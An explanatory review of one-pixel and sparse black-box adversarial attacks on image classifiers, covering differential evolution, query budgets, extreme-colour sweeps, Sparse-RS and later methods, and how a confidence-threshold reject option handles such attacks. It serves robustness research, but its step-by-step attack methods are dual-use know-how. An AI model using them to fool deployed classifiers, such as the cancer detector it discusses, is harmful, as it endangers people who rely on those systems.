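# One-pixel adversarial examples and why reject options miss many of them

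## What is an adversarial example, and what does changing one pixel mean?

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives them a wrong label. The one-pixel attack is the extreme case, in which changing the colour of a single pixel makes an image classifier give a wrong label. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) introduced the attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* and measured how well it works. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had changed single pixels earlier, but only as the first step of an attack that altered about 30.

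### From pixels to a confidence

An image classifier is a function that maps pixel values to one number for each possible label. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each with three values (red, green and blue), so the input is 3,072 numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each value runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide it by 255 to rescale it to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the classifier knows three labels, cat, dog and frog, and the picture shows a cat. The network's last layer produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, such as 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for frog. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 54.6, 12.2 and 1.6, and then divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The classifier answers "cat" because cat has the largest probability, and that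 probability, 0.80, is its confidence. Softmax guarantees that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier with a confidence of 0.80 is right 80% of the time.

The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest logit of any other class, here 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. Suppose someone changes one pixel and the logits become 2.8, 3.4 and 0.6. The probabilities are then 0.34, 0.62 and 0.04, so the classifier answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.62, and the margin is −0.6. A negative margin always means an error. However, computing the margin requires knowing the true label, while finding the confidence requires only the probabilities.

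### Where the idea comes from

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on classifiers to 2004, before the current generation of neural networks, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. Those early attackers could rewrite as much of a message as they liked, while later researchers working on images tried to make the changes as small as possible.

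The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than 2 levels out of 255.

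The same researchers also tested random noise, and the comparison shows why "on purpose" belongs in the definition. They added so much noise to handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Accuracy fell to zero on deliberately altered digits, even though the distortions were only around 0.06, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise.

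In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added that the model gives its wrong answer "with high confidence". In their best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labelled a panda a gibbon after they had moved every input value by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. On handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. They changed every pixel of the digits by much more, a quarter of the full scale, but people could still read them.

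An adversarial example in the strict sense starts from an image that the classifier gets right. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack on the other 20% is to change nothing. Some published success rates include images that the classifier already got wrong.

### Three ways to measure a change

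"Slightly" needs a number. Researchers mostly use one of three distances between the original image and the altered one:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.
- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much each of them differs.

For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels has changed, so a recoloured pixel counts as one change rather than as many as three. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the same convention in its formula.

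The distances disagree sharply about which changes are small. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels on the 0–1 scale, the arithmetic gives:

| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1 level of 255 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 1,024 |
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One pixel moves by 128 levels in each channel | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1 |

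The second and last rows have nearly the same L2 value, but they differ greatly in L-infinity and L0, and the row with the larger L-infinity value has the smaller L0 value. Turning a black pixel white is a change about 32 times larger than an L-infinity limit of 8 levels allows, and an attacker limited to one pixel cannot change all 1,024. So showing that a classifier resists faint changes to every pixel does not show that it resists a strong change to one.

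The L0 budget, written k, is the number of pixels an attacker may change. A one-pixel attack has k = 1, and the pixel may take any colour. Su and colleagues also tried budgets of three and five.

### The one-pixel problem, stated exactly

Let x be the original image, e the change, and f_adv the probability that the classifier gives to some wrong class. The attacker then wants to

maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1,

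where ‖e‖₀ is the number of changed pixels. Su and colleagues print the constraint as "< d" and set d = 1, which read literally allows zero changed pixels and hence no attack at all. They plainly mean "at most". Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, write it that way.

Most earlier attacks could change every pixel but limited the total strength of the change. A one-pixel attack changes only one pixel, but by any amount. The attacker chooses the pixel's position and its new colour. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 positions and each pixel can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion one-pixel versions of a single picture. That is too many to try one by one, so Su and colleagues used a search method called differential evolution.

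An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each input value. Su and colleagues describe a one-pixel change as a move of any length parallel to one axis. This is exact for greyscale images, but a colour pixel has three values, so changing it lets the attacker reach any point in a three-dimensional box. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, that box is still a very small part of the space around the image.

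### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker can just lower the probability of the true class. This is easier, and with many labels it can be close to trivial. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Siberian husky misclassified as an Alaskan malamute. Raising the probability of a chosen wrong class makes the error more confident as the search goes on, while lowering the probability of the true class need not make any particular wrong label likely.

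Serban and colleagues list a further goal, confidence reduction, where the attacker lowers the classifier's confidence in its label without changing the label. They say the literature on adversarial examples had not explored this goal. Such an attack does harm only when a later decision depends on the confidence.

Attacks also differ in the access they assume. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes. A black-box attacker can only send in images and see the network's outputs. Wiyatno and colleagues consider black-box access more realistic, since outsiders rarely know a system's internals, but they still want white-box tests to measure the worst case.

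Black-box attacks are either score-based, where the attacker sees the probability of every class, or decision-based, where the attacker sees only the final label. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so a score-based attacker who knows the true label can compute the margin exactly and track how each attempt changes it. In the cat example, ln(0.80/0.18) equals the margin of 1.5, up to rounding. A decision-based attacker learns nothing until the label flips. Su and colleagues' attack is score-based because it uses probabilities and no internal information, though they call it "semi-black-box".

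### The test images

Nearly all the figures on one-pixel attacks come from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. One pixel is 0.098% of such an image. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes. Su and colleagues resized these photographs to 227 by 227 pixels before attacking them, so one pixel was about 0.002% of the image and the search space was about 50 times larger than for CIFAR-10. The attack changes a pixel in the resized image that enters the network. A change to one pixel of the full-size photograph would have to survive the resizing first.

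Su and colleagues ran their main experiments on a second version of CIFAR-10, hosted by the competition site Kaggle. Its test set contains 300,000 images, including duplicates, images that are rotated, clipped or blurred, and some that already have a few random bad pixels. They chose it as a more practical test, closer to images with unknown noise. They also ran the attack on the original CIFAR-10 and found the networks harder to fool there, so it matters which version a success rate refers to.

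### Can anyone see the pixel?

A one-pixel attack alters a tiny area of the image but usually changes the pixel's colour a lot. Su and colleagues measured how far the attacked pixel moved in each colour channel, on a scale of 255 levels. The average was 123 levels for AllConv, 133 for Network in Network and 145 for VGG16, all on CIFAR-10, and 158 for AlexNet on ImageNet, or 48% to 62% of the full range. Such a large change is expected, since nothing in the attack's objective favours a smaller one. These measurements complicate the claim by Morshed and colleagues that a one-pixel attack misleads a classifier without perceptible changes to the image. Su and colleagues are more careful, but they also present the small number of pixels as a way of hiding the change.

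Croce and Hein dispute the claim that the changes are invisible. They write that attacks that limit only the number of changed pixels usually give those pixels a completely different colour from their surroundings, which makes them "easily visible". In their illustration, an unrestricted attack changes 0.04% of the pixels, and the changes are easy to see. A version that avoids flat areas and straight edges, and adjusts brightness more than colour, is hard to see but has to change 2.7% of the pixels, nearly 70 times as many.

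*SparseFool* (2018), which presents another attack that changes few pixels, takes the opposite view, that a change to one pixel is so sparse that a viewer can easily ignore it. This view has some support, since Su and colleagues drew red circles around the altered pixels in their printed ImageNet examples so that readers could find them.

No norm can settle whether people will notice a change to an image. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which pixel p-norm distances did not match people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that people hardly notice a slight rotation, even though it produces a large distance. Whether a viewer spots one wrong pixel probably depends on where it is. A bright dot stands out in a clear sky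 but may not in foliage. "Nearly imperceptible" is therefore too strong as a general description. "Inconspicuous", which Wiyatno and colleagues use for changes that people may see without finding them suspicious, is a better word, because a stray dot looks like a sensor fault or a speck of dust.

Serban and colleagues argue that requiring the changes to be tiny often has no security justification, because in most deployments no person is looking at the images. Altered pictures must then be detected automatically, and the most readily available signal is the classifier's own output. A reject option is a rule that allows a classifier to withhold a label, most simply when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In the cat example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would label the original picture and reject the altered one, but with a threshold of 0.6 it would label the altered picture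 a dog.

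## How does an attacker find the pixel without seeing inside the model?

The attacker starts with several hundred random guesses, sends each altered image to the model, and uses the probabilities it returns to decide which guesses to keep and combine. This method is called differential evolution. Storn and Price introduced it in *Differential Evolution* (1997) to minimise functions that a researcher can evaluate but not differentiate, such as the result of a physical experiment as its settings change. An attacker who can query a classifier but not see inside it has a similar problem.

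### Four hundred random pixels

A candidate is a list of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B), which give the pixel's column and row and its new red, green and blue values. The candidate (14, 6, 60, 180, 20), for example, turns the pixel in column 14, row 6 green.

Su and colleagues begin with 400 candidates, drawing each pixel coordinate uniformly from 1 to 32 for CIFAR-10 images and from 1 to 227 for ImageNet images. The attacker therefore tries about 330 different pixels of a CIFAR-10 image before any evolution begins, which is nearly a third of them, but less than 1% of the pixels in an ImageNet image.

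The colours of the first guesses come from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. Colour values can only run from 0 to 255, so nearly a third of the draws fall outside the scale, and about two candidates in three have at least one impossible value. Su and colleagues give no rule for handling these values. If their program moves each one to the nearest limit, many of the first guesses have a colour channel fully on or fully off.

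### Making a child

In each generation, the attacker makes 400 new candidates, called children. To make one child, the attacker picks three existing candidates at random, a, b and c, and computes

child = a + F × (b − c),

where F is the scale factor. Su and colleagues set F to 0.5, so they add half the difference between b and c to a. A worked example:

| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
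| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| b | 20 | 8 | 100 | 220 | 60 |
| c | 14 | 6 | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| b − c | 6 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of b − c | 3 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Child | 13 | 13 | 220 | 50 | 60 |

The child is a red pixel like a, slightly brighter and a few pixels away.

Using differences removes the need to choose a step size for each stage of the search. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences are large and the children land far from their starting points. As the surviving candidates gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink, and the children differ only slightly from their starting points in position and colour. Storn and Price contrast this with older evolution strategies, which use a probability distribution fixed in advance to set the size of the changes.

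Standard differential evolution also has a crossover step, which copies some of the parent's numbers into the child. Su and colleagues leave this step out of the one-pixel attack. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) reports a later test of crossover on an attack that changes five pixels. Across nine crossover settings, the success rate on the AllConv network stayed between 70.86% and 72.29%. Raising the scale factor from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the rate only from 70.63% to 72.00%. Each range amounts to about seven of the 500 images attacked, too few to rank the settings.

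They interpret the crossover result as a sign that a pixel's effect depends on its position and colour together, so changing either one alone usually makes the attack fail. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Their five-pixel search also rewarded faint changes, with three times the weight given to lowering the true class's probability.

### The plus sign in the paper

The earlier version of the one-pixel paper prints the rule with a plus sign, as a + F × (b + c). In the example above, that would give (27, 19, 280, 230, 80), but red values only go up to 255. Adding half the sum of two candidates to a third doubles the average, so the average column would rise from 16.5 to 33 in an image with 32 columns, and the average colour value would rise from 128 to 256. With a minus sign, b and c cancel out on average, so the children stay centred on the existing candidates.

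The plus is almost certainly a misprint:

- Storn and Price define the step as adding the "weighted difference" of two candidates to a third.
- *The Differential Evolution Algorithm*, a chapter of the 2005 textbook by Price, Storn and Lampinen, prints the rule with a minus.
- DeepRobust, a published library of attacks and defences, subtracts in its code, which its developers adapted from the scientific library SciPy.
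- The later text of the one-pixel paper, which refers readers to the 2019 journal version, has Su and colleagues printing a minus too.

The five-pixel paper repeats the plus, but its next paragraph describes the step as a difference.

### Each child against its own parent

To test each child, the attacker recolours the pixel in a copy of the original image, sends the copy to the model and reads off the probabilities. The attacker then compares the child only with its own parent and keeps the better of the two for the next generation. In DeepRobust's code, the parent stays if they tie.

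The "parent" that a child competes against is just the candidate with the same number in the list. Without crossover, the child inherits nothing from the parent unless the parent happened to be one of the three candidates that produced it, and standard differential evolution excludes the parent from those three.

Comparing each child only with its own parent keeps the population varied. If all 800 parents and children competed for 400 places, the descendants of one successful pixel could fill the population within a few generations and end the search of the rest of the image. Under the one-to-one rule, a mediocre candidate in a far corner survives until its own child beats it. Su and colleagues argue that this variety makes the search less likely than gradient descent to get stuck on a solution that is good but not the best. They don't guarantee that it finds the best one, and Storn and Price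 write that only extensive testing can show whether a method of this kind works.

What counts as "better" depends on the fitness function, the number that the attacker tries to improve. Su and colleagues use two:

- **On CIFAR-10**, they maximise the probability of one chosen wrong class. They run nine searches for each image, one for each wrong class, and count the image as a success for the non-targeted attack if any of the nine works.
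- **On ImageNet**, where the same approach would take 999 searches per image, they run one search that minimises the probability of the true class.

The choice doesn't depend on the dataset alone. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up with the same settings, minimises the probability of the true class throughout. It also counts an attack as successful only if the classifier got the original image right.

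### When the search stops

A search runs for at most 100 generations, but it can stop earlier under a rule that depends on the fitness function. The ImageNet search stops once the true class's probability falls below 5%. The targeted search on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 stops once the target class's probability passes a threshold, which Su and colleagues give as 50% in the earlier text and 90% in the later one.

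The higher figure is probably a correction to the description rather than the result of a new experiment. Both texts give the same success rates for AllConv and VGG16 to two decimal places, although the rate for Network in Network changes from 72.85% to 71.66%. The discrepancy matters for a reject option because a search that runs until 90% tends to produce more confident errors than one that stops at 50%.

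A search can reach its stopping threshold without fooling the model. A targeted search that stops early has succeeded, because a class with more than 50% of the probability must be the model's answer. But on ImageNet, a true class with less than 5% could still be the answer, because the remaining 95% may be spread thinly over 999 other classes. Su and colleagues therefore end by comparing the true class with the most probable wrong class.

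They also plotted the true class's probability in each generation for some of the successfully attacked images. It fell smoothly on some images and dropped abruptly between generations on others. The fall would probably be smooth while the search adjusts the colour of a pixel it has already found, and abrupt when a child has a much better pixel, but the plots don't distinguish changes of colour from changes of pixel. The probability fell less on AlexNet, the ImageNet network, than on the CIFAR-10 networks.

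### How many queries it takes

Su and colleagues measure cost in evaluations, the number of altered images whose probabilities the attacker has to obtain. With 400 candidates and 100 generations, the maximum is 40,000. The averages were well below that:

| Network | Average evaluations | Equivalent generations |
|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | 12,400 | 31 |
| AllConv | 16,000 | 40 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 50 |
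| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 25,600 | 64 |

A typical search tries about 20,000 of the 17 billion possible changes to a CIFAR-10 image, or around one in a million. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take 20 seconds, while trying every change would take more than six months. A resized ImageNet photograph has about 865 billion possible changes, and the average search tried about one in 34 million. Su and colleagues kept the same limits for these larger images because they were short of time.

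The non-targeted results on CIFAR-10 took more evaluations than the averages suggest, if those averages count a single search, as the 40,000 limit implies. An image that withstands all nine targeted searches can take 360,000 evaluations. For the targeted attacks on the original CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues cut the settings to 300 candidates and 50 generations, or 15,000 evaluations per search. They explained that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded in early generations. That seems inconsistent with averages of 31 to 50 generations, unless the label usually flipped early and the search continued until the target class reached the stopping threshold.

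A failed search is weak evidence that an image is safe, because it leaves nearly all possible changes untried. Su and colleagues expect that more generations or more candidates would raise their success rates, and they suggest that a more advanced evolutionary method might too. Their rates are therefore better read as minimum estimates of the share of tested images that a model can be made to misclassify by changing one pixel.

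### Does evolution beat guessing?

Su and colleagues tested whether differential evolution helps by comparing it with a random attack on the Kaggle images. The random attack repeatedly picks a random pixel, gives it a random colour and checks the model's label.

| Network | Success, differential evolution | Success, random | Confidence, differential evolution | Confidence, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
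| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 79.40% | 87.73% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 75.02% | 75.83% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 65.25% | 59.90% |

Differential evolution succeeded more often than random guessing on every network. The gap was smallest on AllConv, at 19 percentage points, and largest on VGG16, where differential evolution succeeded about four times as often. The random attack's errors on AllConv were more confident on average. This does not make guessing a better way to produce confident errors, because Su and colleagues recorded the highest confidence among all the random tries on each image, and the images on which guessing succeeds are probably easier to attack.

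How much the comparison shows depends on how many guesses the random attack had, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Su and colleagues say in one paragraph that they repeat the random change 100 times per image, and in the next that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. The two figures can't both be right for a single image, and 80,000 is twice the maximum for one of their evolutionary searches. Counting 400 parents and 400 children in each of 100 generations would give 80,000, but the parents don't need a second query.

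Su and colleagues conclude from the random attack's results that vulnerable pixels are "quite common" in AllConv and Network in Network. The results support this well if the attack made 100 tries per image, but with 80,000 tries it would find vulnerable changes even if they were rare. If 1% of all possible one-pixel changes to an image flip its label, 100 random tries have a 63% chance of finding one. With 80,000 tries, the chance is the same if only one change in 80,000 flips the label.

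If the random attack had only 100 tries, some of differential evolution's advantage would come from trying more changes. A single evolutionary search could use up to 400 times as many tries, and the reported success rates draw on nine such searches per image. The comparison still suggests that the probabilities help guide the search, especially on VGG16, but it doesn't measure how much.

### Why the attacker needs probabilities

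Su and colleagues call their attack "semi-black-box" because it depends on the model's probabilities. The search uses them only to decide whether a child is better than its parent. Only their order matters, so an interface that returns the logarithms of the probabilities works just as well. Rounding the probabilities makes the search harder because it creates ties.

Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 99.97%, and changing a certain pixel lowers it to 99.62%. The wrong classes now share more than ten times as much probability as before, so the change is promising. But if the interface rounds to whole percentages, both values appear as 100%, the child doesn't beat its parent, and the attacker discards it. If none of the early candidates lowers the rounded probability, the population stays the same, and each new generation is another set of random combinations of the first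 400 guesses. Rounding hinders the attacker less when the model is already unsure about an image, because one pixel can then move the probability by several percentage points.

Hiding some of the probabilities affects the two fitness functions differently. Suppose a service returns only the top label and its confidence. An attacker trying to lower the true class's probability can still measure progress, because the true class remains the top label until the attack succeeds. An attacker trying to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class can't measure progress until that class becomes the top label.

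If the service returns only the label, all unsuccessful candidates tie, and differential evolution is little better than guessing until one of them flips the label. The random attack's 15.57% success rate on VGG16 gives a rough idea of how often guessing works. But hiding the probabilities doesn't stop the right pixel from flipping the label, and other attacks can search for it using labels alone.

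A medical example shows what happens when the scores barely vary. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked a breast cancer detector from IBM's CODAIT centre. They queried it through a web interface that returned one score between 0 and 1, the model's confidence that a 64 by 64 pixel tissue image showed mitosis, or cell division. They used 200 candidates and SciPy's differential evolution, which stops when the candidates' scores are nearly equal.

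On images labelled "normal", 80,520 of the 80,725 searches stopped right after the starting population, as did 1,594 of the 5,343 searches on images labelled "mitosis". Korpihalkola and colleagues count these searches as failures but leave them out when they report that 84% of the attacks on normal images and 91% of those on mitosis images pushed the score past 0.5. With the early stops included, the rates are about 0.2% and 64%.

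Using a stricter definition of "nearly equal" in the stopping rule did not produce more successes. In most of these cases, the model's score probably hardly depended on any single pixel, so the interface was not hiding a useful signal. An attacker who sees only scores that barely change cannot easily tell whether the model is insensitive or the service is rounding its output.

### Weak default settings in a common library

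Many people who test a classifier against the one-pixel attack use a ready-made version. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, includes one that follows the same general method, encoding each candidate as a position and a colour, using the same two fitness functions and skipping crossover. But by default it runs a much smaller search, with 10 candidates and 10 generations.

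With these default settings, SciPy allows at most 11 × 10 = 110 evaluations, including those of the starting population. The library adds one check per generation to see whether the label has flipped. The original attack by Su and colleagues allows about 40,000 evaluations, more than 300 times as many. Its 400 starting candidates cover about a third of the positions in a CIFAR-10 image, while the default run's ten cover at most 1%.

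Torchattacks also stops as soon as the label flips, regardless of the model's confidence. Its adversarial images may therefore lie just past the decision boundary, where a confidence threshold is more likely to reject them.

The default version is a very weak test of a classifier. Setting the number of candidates to 400 and the number of steps to 100 restores the original attack's budget, but the early stop remains unless the user changes the code.

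## What other black-box methods change only a few pixels?

Differential evolution is one of several searches that an attacker can run without seeing inside the model. Most of the others change more pixels, from about 20 to several hundred, which lets them succeed more often or use fewer queries. Some need the model's probabilities, some need only its label, and some rely mainly on a copy of the model.

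### Local search

One of the earliest of these attacks started by changing single pixels. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked a pixel at random, replaced its values with stronger ones of the same sign, and checked whether the label changed. They made half as many tries per image as it has pixels. Small changes were sometimes enough. In one example, changing a single pixel made the network label an automobile as a truck, and in another, a cat as a dog. At the strongest setting, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images flipped the label when changed.

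That 80% greatly overstates what a one-pixel attack can do. Networks usually receive normalised pixel values, which lie within a few units of zero, but the strongest setting changed the pixel to plus or minus 100. Ordinary image files can't store such a value, whereas Su and colleagues allow only real colours.

To produce valid images, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan turned to local search, which looks for new pixels near the ones that worked in the previous round:

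1. Pick a tenth of the pixels at random, or about 100 in a CIFAR-10 image.
2. Change each one strongly in its own copy of the image, and ask the model for the true class's probability.
3. Take the five pixels that lowered this probability most and change them in the working image, keeping their values valid.
4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, gather the pixels in a small square around each of the five and return to step 2.

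The search runs for at most 150 rounds, so it can change up to 750 pixels. Each round after the first can take up to 500 queries. The trial changes in step 2 may still push pixel values outside the valid range, so the published attack assumes that the model accepts such inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate of a Network in Network model from 16.54% to 97.89%, so it succeeded on about 97% of the images that the model originally got right. The successful attacks changed an average of 3.24% of the pixels, or about 33 per image. On ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, they changed 0.40% to 0.55% of the pixels, or between 200 and 280.

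The search stops as soon as the label changes, so it doesn't select for confident errors. Even so, the average confidence was 72% on that CIFAR-10 network. It was 47% on a version trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and below 31% on the ImageNet networks.

### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the neighbourhoods and swapped pixels at random. "RS" stands for random search. Their attack uses only extreme colours, with each channel either fully off or fully on. There are eight of these: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. With a budget of k pixels, the attack works as follows:

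1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Query the model and compute the loss, which in a non-targeted attack is the margin.
3. Restore the original colours of some of the changed pixels, chosen at random. Pick the same number of untouched pixels and give them random extreme colours.
4. Query the model again. Keep the swap if the loss fell, and undo it if not.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

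The attacker swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, it starts by swapping seven or eight at a time and swaps only one at a time after 4,000 queries.

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on two ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries for non-targeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones:

| Network | Goal | Pixels | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
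|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Any wrong label | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| VGG-16 | Any wrong label | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| VGG-16 | Chosen label | 150 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| ResNet-50 | Chosen label | 150 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The means are far above the medians because the attack succeeds quickly on most images but takes thousands of queries on a few. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of each image, about the same share as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker can spread them over 50 places.

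Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. When each attack could change up to 50 pixels, the white-box attack PGD₀ raised the two networks' error rates to 87.0% and 81.2%, while Sparse-RS raised them to 98.2% and 95.8%. PGD₀ uses gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, but completely recolouring a pixel is a large change.

### Why it helps to keep only improvements

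Sparse-RS chooses its swaps at random, so its strength must come from step 4. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a simple model of why that step matters. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are "helpful", meaning that changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds once at least 10 of them are helpful.

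First take an attacker who accepts every step and has no useful information about which pixels are helpful. Each set of 20 is then in effect a fresh random draw, which contains about one helpful pixel on average. The probability that it contains 10 or more is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels out of 20. That is about one success in 70 million steps.

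The attacker could instead swap one pixel at a time and keep only improvements. A swap improves the set if it replaces an unhelpful pixel with a helpful one. If the set starts with no helpful pixels, every removal is harmless and 50 of the 1,004 pixels outside the set are helpful, so the first improvement takes about 20 steps. The tenth takes 1 / (11/20 × 41/1,004), or about 45 steps, because 9 of the 20 pixels in the set are already helpful and only 41 helpful ones remain outside. All ten improvements together take about 300 steps.

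Real images don't have 50 equally helpful pixels, but the model's assumption that pixel effects add together was close to true on the networks tested. The effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. Partial progress therefore tends to remain after the next swap.

With a budget of one pixel, an attacker has no partial set to build on. If 50 of the 1,024 pixels can each flip the label alone, both attackers need about 20 tries. Sparse-RS's memory doesn't help here, because each swap replaces the old pixel with an unrelated one. Differential evolution can still use partial progress by adjusting the position and colour of a promising pixel.

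### Trying every extreme colour

With one pixel and eight colours, the attacker doesn't need a clever search on CIFAR-10. Trying all eight extreme colours at all 1,024 positions takes

8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries.

Su and colleagues' differential evolution averaged 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 networks, so the full sweep takes at most two-thirds as many queries as the lowest of those averages. The sweep also covers all nine wrong labels at once, whereas differential evolution needed a separate search for each.

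An attacker who wants only one wrong label can try the combinations in random order and stop at the first success. If 1% of them flip the label, that takes about 100 queries on average. Working through a list is also more efficient than Sparse-RS's blind draws, which can repeat combinations. After 10,000 blind draws, any particular combination still has about a 30% chance of being untried.

The sweep is much less practical for larger images. At the 227 by 227 pixels that Su and colleagues used for ImageNet, it takes 412,232 queries, 16 times their average for differential evolution. CornerSearch, an attack by Croce and Hein, begins with the same sweep to rank the pixels before combining them. Croce and colleagues point out that on ImageNet this first phase alone takes more than 40 times as many queries as a 10,000-query limit allows.

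The sweep can also miss successful attacks because it tries only 8 of about 16.8 million colours at each position, those with every channel at its minimum or maximum. If the logits depended linearly on a pixel's colour channels, one of these eight would always raise one class's logit the most relative to another's, because each channel would have its largest effect at one end of its range. Neural networks are not linear, so a dull orange might flip the label where all eight fail.

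Su and colleagues' attack moved each channel by 123 to 145 levels on average on CIFAR-10. Setting a channel to 0 or 255 at random moves it by 127.5 levels on average, whatever its starting value, so these figures don't show whether the attack used mostly extreme colours or many intermediate ones. A sweep of extreme colours that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that the image is safe, although it does test every position, which differential evolution may not.

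Exhaustive testing becomes impractical at two pixels, because there are 523,776 pairs of positions and 64 colour combinations for each pair, or about 33.5 million images to try. To change two or more pixels, an attacker needs a search that builds on partial success.

### Newer attacks that use probabilities

*Pixle* (Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) describes an attack that copies pixels from a small patch of an image to random positions elsewhere in it, so it adds no new colours. In each cycle, the attack tries up to 50 copies and keeps the one that most lowers the true class's probability. On CIFAR-10, it fooled a ResNet on every image tested, with an average of 119 queries and 26.8 changed pixels. Fooling a VGG-11 took an average of 80 queries and 20.1 pixels. In one ImageNet example, copying a single pixel made the classifier label a bird as a vase.

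Ponponi and colleagues report that the one-pixel attack needed about 5,100 queries on average and succeeded on 64.7% and 84.5% of the images for the same two networks. These figures come from a version of Su and colleagues' attack that changes five pixels and uses 100 candidates for 50 generations, a quarter of the original candidates and half the original generations. This version makes at most 5,100 queries, including those for the starting population, so the reported average is roughly the maximum and is little help in estimating how many queries a successful search needs.

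More recent work has moved towards larger marks. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, draw thin rectangles that look like scratches. Their attack adds the rectangles that most reduce the model's confidence in its original label, and then tries to replace them one by one with better ones. They compared it with IMPACT, a 2025 attack that evolves irregular patches, and Patch-RS, a version of Sparse-RS that places one square patch. The table gives the success rates and average queries for non-targeted attacks on ImageNet networks, at a nominal 1% of the image area and a limit of 10,000 queries:

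| Network | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8%, 1,469 | 90.0%, 1,518 | 88.2%, 1,990 |
| VGG-16 | 100%, 231 | 94.6%, 1,310 | 92.4%, 1,562 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.8%, 1,106 | 88.4%, 1,652 | 86.2%, 2,175 |

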